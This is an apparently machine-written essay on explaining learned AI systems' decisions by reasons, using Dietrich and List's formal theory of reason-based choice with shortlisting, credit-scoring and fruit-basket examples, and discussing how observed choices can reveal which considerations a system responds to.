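# Explaining AI decisions by reasons: which considerations a learned system acts on, and how they can be known

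## What is it to explain a choice by reasons?

AI systems now help decide who gets a loan or a job and whether a tumour is malignant. Many of them are learned systems, which a training procedure fits to many past examples, so nobody writes out the rules by which they decide. The research field of explainable AI tries to make such systems understandable and has produced many ways of describing what they do. People often explain their own choices to each other more simply, by giving reasons ("I took the flat because it was near the school"). Whether anyone can explain a learned system's choices in this way depends on what an explanation by reasons contains.

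### Rankings, weights and considerations

Suppose someone asks why you chose a career in teaching rather than banking. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) use this example to argue that "because I preferred it" explains very little. A better answer is that you saw teaching as a way to contribute to society and promote learning, saw banking as a way to make money and support the economic status quo, and cared more about what teaching offered.

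Explaining a choice by saying "I preferred it" fits the classical theory of rational choice, which represents a person's choices by one ranking of the options, such that she always picks the highest-ranked option available. If she takes an apple whenever there is one, and a banana over a coconut, then the ranking apple, banana, coconut fits everything she does. The claim that a ranking fits her choices has some content, because it could have been false. If she had picked the apple from all three fruits but the banana when only the apple and banana were on offer, no ranking would have fitted. But the ranking doesn't explain why the apple comes first. Dietrich and List note that many economists regard the ranking as a compact record of the choices, and on that view citing it comes close to repeating the choice. The ranking is also of little help when she is offered a fruit she has never encountered.

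An AI system's choice is usually explained by listing how much weight each feature carried. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, describes Nora, a competent candidate rejected by a hiring algorithm that has learned to map features of a CV to expected job performance. Standard tools could tell Nora how important each feature was to the prediction, such as how long she stayed in her last job. This is more than a ranking would tell her. But *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) distinguishes explanations of which attributes a system used from explanations of how it used them, and places importance statistics in the first group. A high importance score for "years in last job" is compatible with a system that responds to steadiness, to age, or to some pattern in the records that has no ordinary name.

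An explanation by reasons cites considerations, which are properties of an option or its setting that the chooser treats as counting for or against choosing it. In Dietrich and List's example, a shopper choosing a yoghurt considers whether it is low-fat, fruit-flavoured and free of artificial sweeteners. She ignores whether the label has an odd number of letters and, like many consumers, may also ignore whether the producer is sustainable. Considerations need not match the inputs a system receives. For example, "promotes learning" can be a consideration even if no input field records it.

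### Three kinds of reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative, motivating and explanatory reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the agent responds to it. A motivating reason is a consideration the agent acted on. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why the action happened, including causes the agent would never cite.

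Maria Alvarez, the entry's original author, separates motivating from explanatory reasons with a case that Cappelen and Dever (2021) quote in *Making AI Intelligible*. John finds out that Peter has betrayed him, and punches Peter. John's motivating reason is a fact about Peter, that he betrayed John. John's knowledge of the betrayal also explains the punch, since he presumably would not have punched Peter without it. But that knowledge is a fact about John, and it is not his reason for punching Peter. The case leaves open whether a betrayal is a normative reason to punch anyone.

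The consideration that moves someone can be false. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he sees it, she has been unfaithful, though she has not. His jealousy helps to explain the murder, but when he deliberates he thinks about her supposed infidelity, not his jealousy.

Many things can be explanatory reasons for what an AI system does, including its training data, the numbers inside the network, and bugs in its code. Philosophers dispute whether such a system can also have motivating reasons in the sense that a person does. While that dispute continues, the phrase "treats as relevant" can be read as a claim only about which properties a system's choices respond to, without assuming that the system has a mind.

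Whether a system treats a consideration as relevant is a separate question from whether that consideration ought to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will also reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it. She therefore does something there is good reason to do, but the reason she acts on ought not to have counted, and nobody could discover that reason by reading the tax bill.

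People mistake an answer to either question for an answer to the other. A bank may show that repayment history is a sound ground for refusing loans without showing that its system refused anyone on that ground. A critic may show that the system relied on postcodes, but she must still argue that postcodes should not count. Kasirzadeh makes the related point that a map of the features the model picked out might indicate how it reached its prediction, but gives Nora no ground for trusting that prediction.

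*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) observes that people often challenge each other's reasons, either by denying that a reason is valid or by pointing to another that overrides it. Both kinds of challenge require someone to have stated the reason. The paper counts something as a reason only if it is sufficient grounds for the decision. Philosophers more commonly use the word in a weaker sense. For example, a joke's being funny is a reason to tell it, even when the embarrassment it would cause is a stronger reason to keep quiet. A consideration can likewise count towards a decision without settling it.

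### What training leaves in a network

Cappelen and Dever imagine that Lucie applies for a mortgage on her bank's website. SmartCredit, an AI system, gives her a credit score of 550, and the bank's software rejects her application because of that score. Lucie asks why, and the bank tries honestly to explain.

SmartCredit is a neural network with ten layers of 128 simple units and about 150,000 connections between them. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, applies a mathematical function to them and passes the result to the next layer. A number on each connection sets how strongly one unit affects another. These numbers and the coefficients in the units' functions are the network's parameters. (They are different from the weights in an explanation like Nora's, which score whole inputs such as time in a job.) To train the network, its programmers start with millions of old cases, each with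 the score that a human credit assessor gave. They feed in a case, compare the network's output with the assessor's score, and let an automatic procedure adjust the parameters slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. They repeat this many times. Trained on other data, the same network could have learned to predict people's politics or their favourite films.

This procedure never calls for reasons. It rewards closeness to the assessors' scores, however the system reaches them. The assessors presumably had reasons, but the database contains only a number for each applicant. So when Lucie points to a unit in the middle of the network and asks what its output of 13,483 has to do with her creditworthiness, the bank has no answer. It can show her which of the roughly 100,000 numbers in her input represent her income, her late card payments and the fans of French film she follows on Twitter,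 but it can't tell her what SmartCredit did with any of them.

A network may also end up tracking a property that nobody had in mind. Cappelen and Dever consider a stop-sign detector trained on two piles of photographs, one with stop signs and one without. The detector could succeed in training by tracking any property that most of the first pile has and most of the second lacks. A few bits of coloured tape can make image-recognition systems fail on an object that people still identify easily, which suggests that the systems were tracking something that merely coincided with the object in the training pictures. A credit scorer could likewise agree with good assessors on all the old cases by tracking properties that no assessor would have considered.

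Lucie has found only that parameters come without labels, and it does not follow that a network has no considerations. Brain tissue comes without labels too, and Cappelen and Dever point out that people have explained and justified their actions without knowing anything about the networks in their skulls. They are tempted to conclude that internal structure is irrelevant to explanation by reasons, and that looking for reasons there is bound to fail. But their example supports only the weaker conclusion that looking inside is unnecessary. It might still be useful, especially with a network, because one can read and change every number in it.

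SmartCredit outputs only a score, like the classifiers that tag photographs or filter spam, and Lucie cannot ask it anything. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is also a neural network whose parameters come from repeated error reduction, but it is trained on text to predict what comes next, and developers usually train it further to respond to requests. Given Lucie's file, it can return a decision and, if she asks, a paragraph about her late payments. The paragraph contains a stated reason, a consideration that a person or system cites in words for its choice. This paragraph is more output from the same network, and it may or may not match what drove the decision. So although it looks like the explanation the bank could not give her, Lucie would still need to find out whether it is accurate.

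People's explanations of their own choices can also seem inconsistent. *Talking Back* (2025) gives the example of someone on a hiring panel who explains the choice of one candidate by her PhD and high publication rate, and on a different occasion explains another choice by extensive industrial experience and large grant income. The two explanations may contradict each other, or the posts may have been different.

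### The same options, a different choice

The hiring panel example involves context, meaning the available options and the circumstances in which they are offered. Dietrich and List give a clearer example. A professor votes for a university reform if the dean and the president followed the proper procedures before the vote, and against it if they breached them. The reform and its consequences are the same in both cases.

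No ranking of "reform" and "no reform" fits both votes. One can rescue the ranking by splitting the options, so that "reform after a fair procedure" and "reform after a breach" become different things to vote for. But whoever does this has slipped the professor's consideration into the names of the options, and might as well say outright that she cares about procedure. Weights on the reform's own features do no better, because those features never changed. (Dietrich and List go on to build a formal theory for cases of this sort.)

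The two votes alone do not prove the explanation. She may dislike this dean and have used the breach as an excuse. To check, we would need to see how she votes when a dean she likes commits the same breach. A hiring system that recommended Nora in March and rejected her for an identical post in June needs the same sort of check, because the other applicants might have changed, or merely the layout of the form.

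### Why this rather than that

Everyday explanation has its own standards. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys over 250 social science publications on explanation and draws out findings that Miller, a computer scientist, thought most AI researchers did not know. One is that explanations are contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another, which Miller calls the foil. Explanations are also selective. People rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event, and are used to picking one or two causes out of a possibly infinite number. They also tend to find statistics unsatisfying on their own, so someone told that "applicants like you default more often" will usually still ask why.

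Which reasons explain a choice depends largely on the alternative it is compared with. Teaching pays a salary, which may matter a great deal to you, but banking pays one too, so the salary cannot explain why you chose teaching rather than banking. The same is true of the weights a system gives to different considerations. Kasirzadeh compares Nora with Aron, who has a very similar CV but stayed longer in his job, and who gets the post. If they have the same degree, education cannot explain to Nora why he got the job and she did not, even if it carries the largest weight in the whole system.

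Questioners rarely say which foil they have in mind. When asked why he robbed banks, the bank robber Willie Sutton replied "because that's where the money is", which explains why he robbed banks rather than other places. The questioner had wondered why he robbed anything. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses the story to introduce an experiment with 200 people and 15 short scenarios. One group read a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?" and picked the foil they thought the questioner meant. Other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead predicted the chosen foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. The three measures overlap heavily, so the results are better evidence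 about which one predicts best than about how people work out the foil.

Four language models did the same task. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice of foil matched the human one in 12 of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.2's in 10, and those of two small models in 6 and 5. A system that picks the wrong foil can give Lucie a true answer to a question she did not ask. She might want to know why the bank refused her rather than her neighbour, why it refused her now when it lent to her five years ago, or what she would have to change. Strictly, the last question calls for a counterfactual explanation, which looks for small changes to the input that would alter the outcome. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) says that people often confuse this with a contrastive explanation, which clarifies the difference between two outcomes.

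People ask contrastive questions, but they don't always prefer contrastive answers. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) compared six styles of explanation across written scenarios that included a refused loan. Contrastive explanations were not in general the most preferred or the easiest to understand, and the results depended on the person and the kind of decision. Miller's finding is therefore a safer guide to what people ask than to what they will find clear. Contrastive explanations were, however, significantly shorter in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The same paper cites an experiment on self-driving cars in which people who got contrastive explanations understood the car no better than people who got plain "why" explanations, but were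 significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. If Lucie means to dispute the refusal, she may care more about assigning accountability.

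## How can context-dependent choices be described by what the chooser treats as relevant?

If a professor votes for a reform after a fair procedure but against it after a breach, we can describe her choices by saying that she cares about procedure. Franz Dietrich and Christian List built a formal theory of such descriptions, which lets us check whether a proposed set of considerations yields the choices it is meant to explain. They write about human choosers, but the only data their theory needs is a record of what the chooser picked in each situation, which we can also collect for a learned system.

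They wanted to bring together two ways of talking about choice. Philosophers tend to discuss actions in terms of reasons, while decision theorists work with preferences and beliefs. According to *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2018), the gap between the two remained large despite this attempt.

### Options, contexts and properties

The theory starts with a set of options and a set of contexts. Each context K makes some of the options available, and [K] is the set of those available options. In classical choice theory, a context is just a list of the available options. Dietrich and List also let it include the circumstances, such as the background music, the room temperature, which option is the default, or whether the chooser is sober. Different contexts can therefore offer the same options, as when a supermarket switches from classical music to pop without changing what it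 sells.

For each context K, the chooser's choice function C gives a set C(K), which contains the option she chooses from [K], or several options if they tie.

Everything described so far can be observed except how the chooser sees the options, which the explanation has to supply. Dietrich and List argue against skipping this step by defining each option from the start as the bundle of properties she cares about. They point out that nobody knows what she cares about before studying her choices, and that she may care about different things on different occasions. Also, a slice of cake that is the largest on one plate and the second largest on another is, in a perfectly good sense, the same slice.

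The cake also shows why a property can't always belong to an option alone. Dietrich and List therefore attach properties to pairs (x, K), where x is an option and K a context. This gives three kinds of property:

- An *option property* depends only on the option. A low-fat yoghurt is low-fat in every shop.
- A *context property* depends only on the context, for example whether the shop stocks premium brands, or whether it is evening.
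- A *relational property* depends on both. A yoghurt may be the cheapest on one shelf and not on another.

Two different properties can also apply to exactly the same pairs. "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" describe the same yoghurts, but shoppers may respond to them differently, and the theory needs a way to describe those who do.

The modeller first lists the admissible properties, meaning those that might affect the choices. P(x, K) is the set of listed properties that option x has in context K. P(K) is the set of listed context properties that K has.

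### The reasons structure

A reasons structure is a pair (M, ≥). The salience function M gives the set M(K) of properties that the chooser cares about in each context K. The relation ≥ ranks bundles of properties in the same way in every context.

The chooser looks at each option and sees only the properties she cares about. The option as she perceives it is

x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K),

that is, the properties that x has in K and that also belong to M(K). She then takes an option whose perceived bundle ranks at least as high as that of every available alternative:

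C(K) = the options x in [K] such that x_K ≥ y_K for every y in [K].

If this rule yields her actual choices in every context, the reasons structure explains them in Dietrich and List's sense. The explanation can fail if the ranking has gaps or cycles, because the rule may then select nothing in some contexts where she did choose something.

The one constraint on M is that it must be the same in any two contexts with the same context properties. In symbols, if P(K) = P(K′), then M(K) = M(K′). This means a modeller can't explain an awkward choice just by saying that the chooser had started to care about something else. She also has to identify a feature of the situation that could account for the shift.

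### Polite Pauline and Weak-willed William

Dietrich and List adapt the economist Amartya Sen's story about a polite dinner guest, whose host passes round a basket of fruit in three sizes. The admissible properties are of three kinds. "Big", "medium" and "small" are option properties. "Polite" is a relational property, which a fruit has when it is not the last of its kind in the basket. "Chocolate-offering" is a context property, which holds when the basket contains a chocolate-covered fruit.

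Polite Pauline always cares about size and politeness, so M(K) is {big, medium, small, polite} for every basket. She ranks the bundles as follows:

{big, polite} > {medium, polite} > {small, polite} > {big} > {medium} > {small}.

Suppose she is offered two small apples and a big banana. She perceives each apple as {small, polite} and the banana, the only one of its kind, as {big}, and she takes an apple. If someone else had already eaten one of the apples, she would perceive the remaining apple as just {small} and the banana still as {big}, and she would take the banana. No ranking of the fruits themselves fits both choices, because the apple would have to be both above and below the banana. Her ranking of bundles fits both without changing, with {small, polite} above {big} and {big} above {small}.

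Weak-willed William has the same ranking as Pauline and usually cares about the same properties. But the smell of chocolate makes him lose his inhibitions, so when the basket contains a chocolate-covered fruit, M(K) contains only the sizes and no longer includes "polite". If the host adds a small chocolate-covered pear to the two apples and the banana, Pauline still takes an apple, but William takes the banana.

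Context can matter in two ways. A chooser is *context-related* if she sometimes cares about context properties or relational properties, as Pauline cares about politeness. A chooser is *context-variant* if M changes between contexts, so that she cares about different things in different situations. William is both. Bon-vivant Bonnie, who always takes a largest fruit, is neither. Chocoholic Coco is context-variant but not context-related. He takes a largest fruit when he smells chocolate, because the smell makes him hungry, and otherwise doesn't mind which fruit he gets.

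| | Cares about the same properties in every context | Cares about different properties in different contexts (context-variant) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cares only about option properties** | Bonnie: x_K = P(x) ∩ M | Coco: x_K = P(x) ∩ M(K) |
| **Also cares about context or relational properties (context-related)** | Pauline: x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M | William: x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K) |

Here P(x) stands for the option properties of x, and M without a K stands for a set that is the same in every context. The right-hand side in Bonnie's cell doesn't contain K, so she sees each fruit the same way in every basket. Classical rational choice theory was made for this case.

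The professor's case is like Pauline's. We can suppose that the professor always cares about two properties, "reform" and "breach". After a fair procedure, she compares {reform} with the empty bundle and prefers {reform}. After a breach, she compares {reform, breach} with {breach} and prefers {breach}. Both options then have the breach property, so it can't favour one over the other by itself, but it can still reverse her ranking through its combination with "reform".

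Dietrich and List suggest that context-variance often goes with bounded rationality, as when people reverse a decision because someone has reworded it, and that context-relatedness often goes with more sophisticated behaviour, such as following norms. They don't claim that this always holds, and there are exceptions. A doctor who ignores a patient's cholesterol while the patient is bleeding heavily is context-variant, but she is acting sensibly.

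### A system that shortlists candidates

The same notation can describe a machine's choices. Imagine a learned system that shortlists one of two candidates for a vacancy. Candidate a has long experience (L) and a formal qualification (Q). Candidate b has equally long experience (L) and can start now (N). The context property U holds when the vacancy is urgent. The system picks b when the vacancy is urgent and a when it is not.

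Both contexts offer the same two candidates, so this example works only if contexts can include circumstances. No single ranking of a and b fits the choices, because the ordinary vacancy requires a to be strictly above b and the urgent one requires b to be strictly above a.

Let the admissible properties be L, Q, N and U, and consider this reasons structure:

- For an ordinary vacancy, M = {L, Q}. The system perceives a as {L, Q} and b as {L}.
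- For an urgent vacancy, M = {L, N}. The system perceives a as {L} and b as {L, N}.
- In the ranking, {L, Q} is above {L}, and {L, N} is above {L}.

The rule then selects a for the ordinary vacancy and b for the urgent one, as observed. M also satisfies its constraint, because the two contexts differ in whether they have U. The system belongs in the same cell of the table as Coco. It is context-variant, but it treats only properties of the candidates as relevant, because U never appears in M.

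After the ordinary vacancy, one could explain to candidate b that the system shortlisted a because a had a qualification, and that b's ability to start now did not count for that post. Long experience is in M in both contexts, but b has as much of it as a, so it can't explain why the system preferred a. The ranking does not compare {L, Q} with {L, N}, because the system does not treat both a qualification and an early start as relevant in either context. It therefore doesn't show whether the system ranks a qualification above an early start.

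Saying that the system "perceives" and "cares" here means only that the structure reproduces its choices. Other structures also reproduce those choices, and two observed choices are far too few to tell which structure is right.

### Which choices the theory can explain

Given a particular list of admissible properties, some patterns of choice have no reason-based explanation. Dietrich and List use three axioms to state exactly which patterns have one.

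Under Axiom 1, if two options available in a single context have all the same admissible properties there, the chooser picks both (as tied) or neither.

Axiom 2 compares contexts. If two contexts offer the same bundles of properties, the chooser picks the same bundles in both.

Axiom 3 requires a kind of consistency across contexts. Suppose a bundle S is available in one context and, for each bundle available there, the chooser has picked S in some context where both were available. Then she must pick S in the first context. Axiom 3 implies Axiom 2.

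Theorem 1 states that a choice function has a reason-based explanation if and only if it satisfies Axioms 1 and 3.

Half of this is easy to see. Suppose some reasons structure explains the choices. Axiom 1 then holds because two options with the same admissible properties look the same to the chooser, whatever she cares about, so she can't pick one and reject the other. Axiom 3 holds because a full bundle of properties includes the context properties. If S is available in two contexts, those contexts must have the same context properties, and by the constraint on M the chooser cares about the same things in both. So if S, seen through M, ranked at least as high as another bundle in one context, it does so in the other. If S has ranked at least as high as every bundle now available, it is among the best here too.

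In the other direction, one has to find a reasons structure for any choices that satisfy the axioms. This is always possible: put every admissible property into M in every context, and rank the full bundles by which ones the chooser picked over which others. The theorem therefore guarantees that some structure fits the choices, but not that a believable one does, since few people attend to everything that might matter every time they choose.

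If the modeller in the shortlisting example had left U off the list, both vacancies would have offered the same two bundles, {L, Q} and {L, N}, yet the system picked {L, Q} from one and {L, N} from the other. That violates Axiom 2, so no reasons structure could explain the choices. With U on the list, the urgent vacancy offers {L, Q, U} and {L, N, U} instead, and the conflict disappears. A failed axiom may therefore be a sign that the chooser is responding to something the modeller has not thought of.

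### Why the list of properties needs a limit

Adding U makes the explanation work, but nothing in the mathematics stops a modeller from adding properties until everything fits. Dietrich and List show the extreme case, where each pair of an option and a context counts as a separate property. The list would then include "being a, for the ordinary vacancy" and "being b, for the ordinary vacancy", along with two more for the urgent one. The modeller can put all four into M in every context, then rank "being a, for the ordinary vacancy" above "being b, for the ordinary vacancy" because the system picked a. For the urgent vacancy, the modeller ranks the b property above the a property because the system picked b.

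This recipe works for any choices, even random ones. Each bundle contains a single property that occurs in only one context, so the rankings needed for different contexts cannot conflict. The axioms are therefore trivially true, and the claim that the choices are reason-based is a tautology. The explanation is also useless. It amounts to "the system picked a for the ordinary vacancy because it preferred a for the ordinary vacancy", which is no better than "I preferred teaching".

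So the modeller has to limit in advance the list of properties that might matter, and one might object that this makes the theory ad hoc. Dietrich and List have two replies. The first is that scientific theories are generally tested together with auxiliary assumptions, and a defender can always save the theory by changing those assumptions. When Mercury's orbit failed to match Newton's theory in the nineteenth century, Urbain Le Verrier proposed an extra planet, Vulcan, whose gravity would account for the difference. They argue that the theory of choice is in the same position, and that the assumption about which properties might matter is one of its auxiliary assumptions.

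Dietrich and List's other reply is that classical choice theory has the same problem. If "an apple from this basket" and "an apple from that basket" count as different options, then no option ever turns up twice, and a ranking can fit any behaviour. The classical theory is testable only because economists decide how finely to divide the options, usually without saying so. Dietrich and List at least make that decision explicit.

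They also argue that a specific reasons structure, such as the one for the shortlisting system, is always testable, because it implies definite choices that the chooser might not make. The general claim that *some* reasons structure fits is testable only relative to a suitably limited list.

I find these replies persuasive against the charge of being ad hoc, but they leave open how to draw up the list.

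Dietrich and List compare the task to choosing variables for a statistical regression, where one should be generous within reason. They ask whether a property could make a psychologically plausible difference. This rules out the number of letters on a yoghurt label, because we know enough about shoppers to be confident that they don't count letters.

We know much less about what a learned system might respond to. An image classifier that a few strips of tape can fool is evidently responding to something no psychologist would have listed, and a shortlisting system might respond to the file format of a CV or the layout of the form. Suppose the firm uses a different form for urgent vacancies. A modeller who lists U but not the form will find that urgency explains the choices perfectly, even if the system responds only to the form. The list for a machine therefore has to draw on how its makers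 built and trained it, and probably has to be longer than a list for a person.

### Rain and umbrellas

Even with a sensible list, the properties in M may not be what we ordinarily mean by reasons. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, a post on his philosophy blog, Schwarz sees the theory as a more flexible version of multi-attribute utility theory, an established approach that evaluates each alternative by its attributes. The theory adds that the relevant attributes can change with the context. Schwarz accepts this as a model of where preferences come from, but doubts that it is a model of reasons.

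Suppose you are carrying an umbrella because it's raining. That is a good reason, but you probably don't care about rain for its own sake. Schwarz asks us to describe the alternatives so that they include everything that matters to you. In one, it is raining, you carry the umbrella with your arm in a slightly awkward position, and you stay warm and dry. In the other, it is raining, your hands are free, and you get cold and wet. You prefer the first because you stay warm and dry, although the awkward arm position counts against it. It rains in both, and unless you have a basic desire for rain, the rain isn't one of the properties that make one alternative better than the other.

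Schwarz concludes that reasons have two roles. Some reasons are the things that ultimately matter to a person, such as being warm. Others are facts that suggest an option will promote what matters. Rain, for example, is a reason to carry an umbrella because the umbrella will keep you dry. On his view, Dietrich and List model only the first kind.

The model can formally include the rain. The options are "carry" and "don't carry", "raining" is a context property, and M contains both "carry" and "raining". Then {carry, raining} ranks above {raining}, while the empty bundle ranks above {carry}. This gets your choices right, in the same way as the professor's, but it does not represent the fact that rain matters only because it would make you wet. If you were walking through a covered arcade, you would stop caring about the rain, and the modeller would have to add the arcade as another context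 property without being able to explain what it has to do with the umbrella.

The shortlisting example has this problem throughout. A recruiter asked why the system picked b might well say "because the vacancy was urgent". In the reasons structure, urgency isn't one of the properties the system weighs. It only makes N relevant. Even N, L and Q are probably not things that an employer ultimately values. Long experience is a sign that someone will do the work well, and an early start means that the work gets done sooner. Most of what appears on a CV matters because of something else, as rain matters to someone who wants to stay dry. A reasons structure that lists L and Q therefore describes what the system's choices respond to, but leaves open whether the system responds to them for the sake of something further, as a person takes an umbrella for the sake of staying dry.

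Schwarz also thinks that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what it is for a property to be salient. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A structure on which you care only about red cups predicts the same choice. Defining the salient properties as those that are your reasons would rule this structure out, but it would then be circular to explain reasons in terms of salience. Serving the coffee in a blue cup would help to show whether taste or colour is salient, but wouldn't by itself explain what salience is.

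### What matters morally, and how

*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) uses the same structure to represent moral theories, which concern what a chooser may do rather than what a chooser does. A rightness function replaces the choice function and gives the permissible options in each context. It may give none, in which case the agent faces a moral dilemma. A relevance function replaces the salience function and specifies which properties matter morally in each context. A weighing relation replaces the chooser's ranking and specifies which sets of properties outweigh which others. An option is permissible if its morally relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every available alternative.

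For example, suppose a planner must divide some benefit between two people, each of whom is entitled to 5 units of welfare. She can give them 10 and 2, or 5 and 5. Three of the theories that Dietrich and List discuss give different answers:

- Utilitarianism treats only total welfare as relevant and ranks more above less. The totals are 12 and 10, so only the unequal division is permissible.
- An entitlement theory treats the satisfaction of each person's entitlement as relevant and counts how many are satisfied. The unequal division satisfies one and the equal division satisfies two, so only the equal division is permissible.
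- Satisficing utilitarianism asks whether an option's total is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative. Since 10 is more than 0.8 times 12, both divisions are permissible.

Total welfare is an option property because it depends only on the division itself. Whether a division satisfies someone's entitlement also depends on what that person is entitled to in the situation, and whether it is good enough by the satisficing test depends on the other divisions available. Dietrich and List call a theory consequentialist if it treats only option properties as relevant, so by their definition utilitarianism is consequentialist and the entitlement and satisficing theories are not. They would call all three universalist, because the same properties matter in every context. A theory on which local customs determine what matters would be relativist. These two distinctions correspond to the two halves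 of the fruit-basket table, with utilitarianism in Bonnie's cell and the entitlement theory in Pauline's.

A context can also include the identity of the person choosing. In Dietrich and List's version of a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, an army captain is about to kill ten innocent people, but offers to spare nine if Jim, who is passing by, kills one. Under a theory that minimises deaths, Jim should accept. Under a theory that forbids killing, it is also relevant whether an option involves a killing by the person choosing. "The captain kills ten" has that property when the captain is choosing but not when Jim is. So this theory requires Jim to refuse, and also forbids the captain from then killing the ten.

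Two moral theories can permit exactly the same acts but give different accounts of what matters. Ethical egoism, the view that everyone should pursue their own interest, has two such versions. In one, different things matter for different people: Ann's welfare matters when Ann is choosing, and Bob's when Bob is. In the other, the same thing matters for everyone, namely the chooser's own welfare. Some philosophers, including Jamie Dreier, think that little is at stake in such cases. Dietrich and List disagree because they think anyone who takes normative reasons seriously should want a moral theory to give the right reasons as well as the right verdicts.

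### Applications to machines

*Engineering Moral Machines* (Fisher, List and colleagues, 2016) reports on a May 2016 seminar where List presented the reason-based format to people who build machines, as one way of writing down a moral theory so that a machine could follow it. Other participants proposed formal logics or the maximisation of expected utility. One attraction of the reason-based format was that it could represent theories in which more than consequences matters, without stretching the word "consequence" to cover everything. The group also discussed the point about theories that agree in their verdicts, and asked whether a moral machine only needs to do the right thing or also needs to do it for the right reasons.

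The following year, in slides for a workshop on verifying autonomous systems, Dietrich and List wrote of an agent that might be "human or robot". They asked whether one could simply give a robot the rightness function and have it carry out the verdicts. A robot with only a table of verdicts would have no verdict to follow in a situation missing from the table, and its designers could not tell from the table why any verdict was there. A reasons structure is a more compact specification. In their example of choosing from a basket of sweets, two properties, a ranking of four bundles, and a rule that politeness stops mattering when the basket contains a Mars or a Snickers determine the right choice from any selection, however many sweets there are.

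In both cases the reasons structure specifies how a machine ought to choose. In the shortlisting example, it instead describes how a system that nobody programmed with reasons does choose. Some of the literature on AI fits this descriptive use. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that when we explain an AI system's behaviour as that of an intentional agent, we attribute to it a set of options and some mechanism for choosing among them. A reasons structure is one such mechanism. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that human preferences are constructed from reasons and values, and that a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, does not explain why someone made the trade-offs it contains. That paper is about what AI systems should learn about people, but its point about utility functions applies equally to a ranking fitted to a machine's choices.

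To use the theory in this way, someone has to say what the system's options are, which circumstances distinguish one context from another, and which properties might matter. For a system that shortlists candidates, the options are obvious. But a chatbot could answer a question in an enormous number of ways, and before asking why it chose one reply rather than another, someone has to decide which replies count as the same option. Two refusals in different words might count as one option or two. As with the apples from different baskets, dividing the options too finely would make any pattern of answers fit the theory.

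## Can a system's choices show which considerations it acts on?

The shortlisting system picked candidate b, who could start now, for the urgent vacancy, and candidate a, who had a formal qualification, for the ordinary one. One explanation is a reasons structure in which the system treats experience and qualifications (L and Q) as relevant for ordinary vacancies, but experience and an early start (L and N) as relevant for urgent ones. The two choices also fit a structure in which the system treats the same things as relevant every time.

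### Ignored or outweighed

Suppose the system always acts on L, Q, N and whether the vacancy is urgent (U). For the ordinary vacancy it perceives a as {L, Q} and b as {L, N}, and it ranks {L, Q} above {L, N}. For the urgent vacancy it perceives a as {L, Q, U} and b as {L, N, U}, and it ranks {L, N, U} above {L, Q, U}. It therefore chooses a for the ordinary vacancy and b for the urgent one, as before.

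On this outweighing explanation, a's qualification counted towards the urgent post, but b's early start counted for more. On the original explanation, the system ignored the qualification for that post. The two explanations give different reasons why a lost, and the choices between her and b cannot show which is right.

A new case can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose another urgent vacancy attracts one candidate with {L, Q} and one with only {L}. The ignoring explanation predicts a tie, because the system perceives both as {L}. On the outweighing explanation, the system compares {L, Q, U} with {L, U}. The observed choices don't determine how it ranks those two bundles, but saying that the qualification was outweighed presumably implies that it counts in a candidate's favor. If so, {L, Q, U} ranks higher and the system picks the qualified candidate.

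In the theory, a chooser can select both options when they tie. Ties are harder to observe in a system that must name one candidate, because it will break the tie somehow, perhaps by taking whoever comes first in the file. The order of the options partly determines which one a language model chooses, so *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), an experiment in which four models chose between pairs of 32 personal qualities, presented every pair in both orders. The shortlisting test needs the same precaution. If the qualified candidate wins in both orders, the system isn't ignoring the qualification, but if whoever is listed first wins each time, the qualification made no difference.

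Even that result would not rule out every explanation on which the system always considers qualifications. Dietrich and List prove that any reasons structure has a behavioural equivalent in which the salient properties never change. Their construction treats as always salient every context property and every property that was salient in any context, then ranks the enlarged bundles to reproduce the original choices. Chocoholic Coco, who cares about the size of a fruit only when he smells chocolate, can be redescribed as always caring about size and chocolate but being indifferent between sizes when there is no chocolate. Similarly, a system that ignores qualifications can be redescribed as one that always considers them but ranks {L, Q, U} and {L, U} as equal. No choice could distinguish the two descriptions, and a candidate would seem to gain little from knowing which is right. Whether her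 qualification was ignored or outweighed is a more substantial question, since some of the system's choices depend on it.

Dietrich and List also define when choices reveal that a property is salient. Roughly, this happens when adding the property to one of two bundles, or removing it from one, changes which bundle the chooser picks while the context properties stay the same. If a shopper prefers moisturiser to sunscreen on a cloudy day, we don't learn whether protection from ultraviolet light matters to her on a sunny one. Likewise, we can't learn from a test on ordinary vacancies which properties matter for urgent ones. Given a sufficiently varied set of contexts, every reasons structure that explains the choices must include all the properties revealed in this way. It may also include others that make no difference, so choices can't rule a property out of the explanation.

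### Red cups and blue cups

In Schwarz's example, coffee comes in red cups and tea in blue ones, so cup colour predicts choices between the drinks as well as taste does. This stops being true when someone serves coffee in a blue cup.

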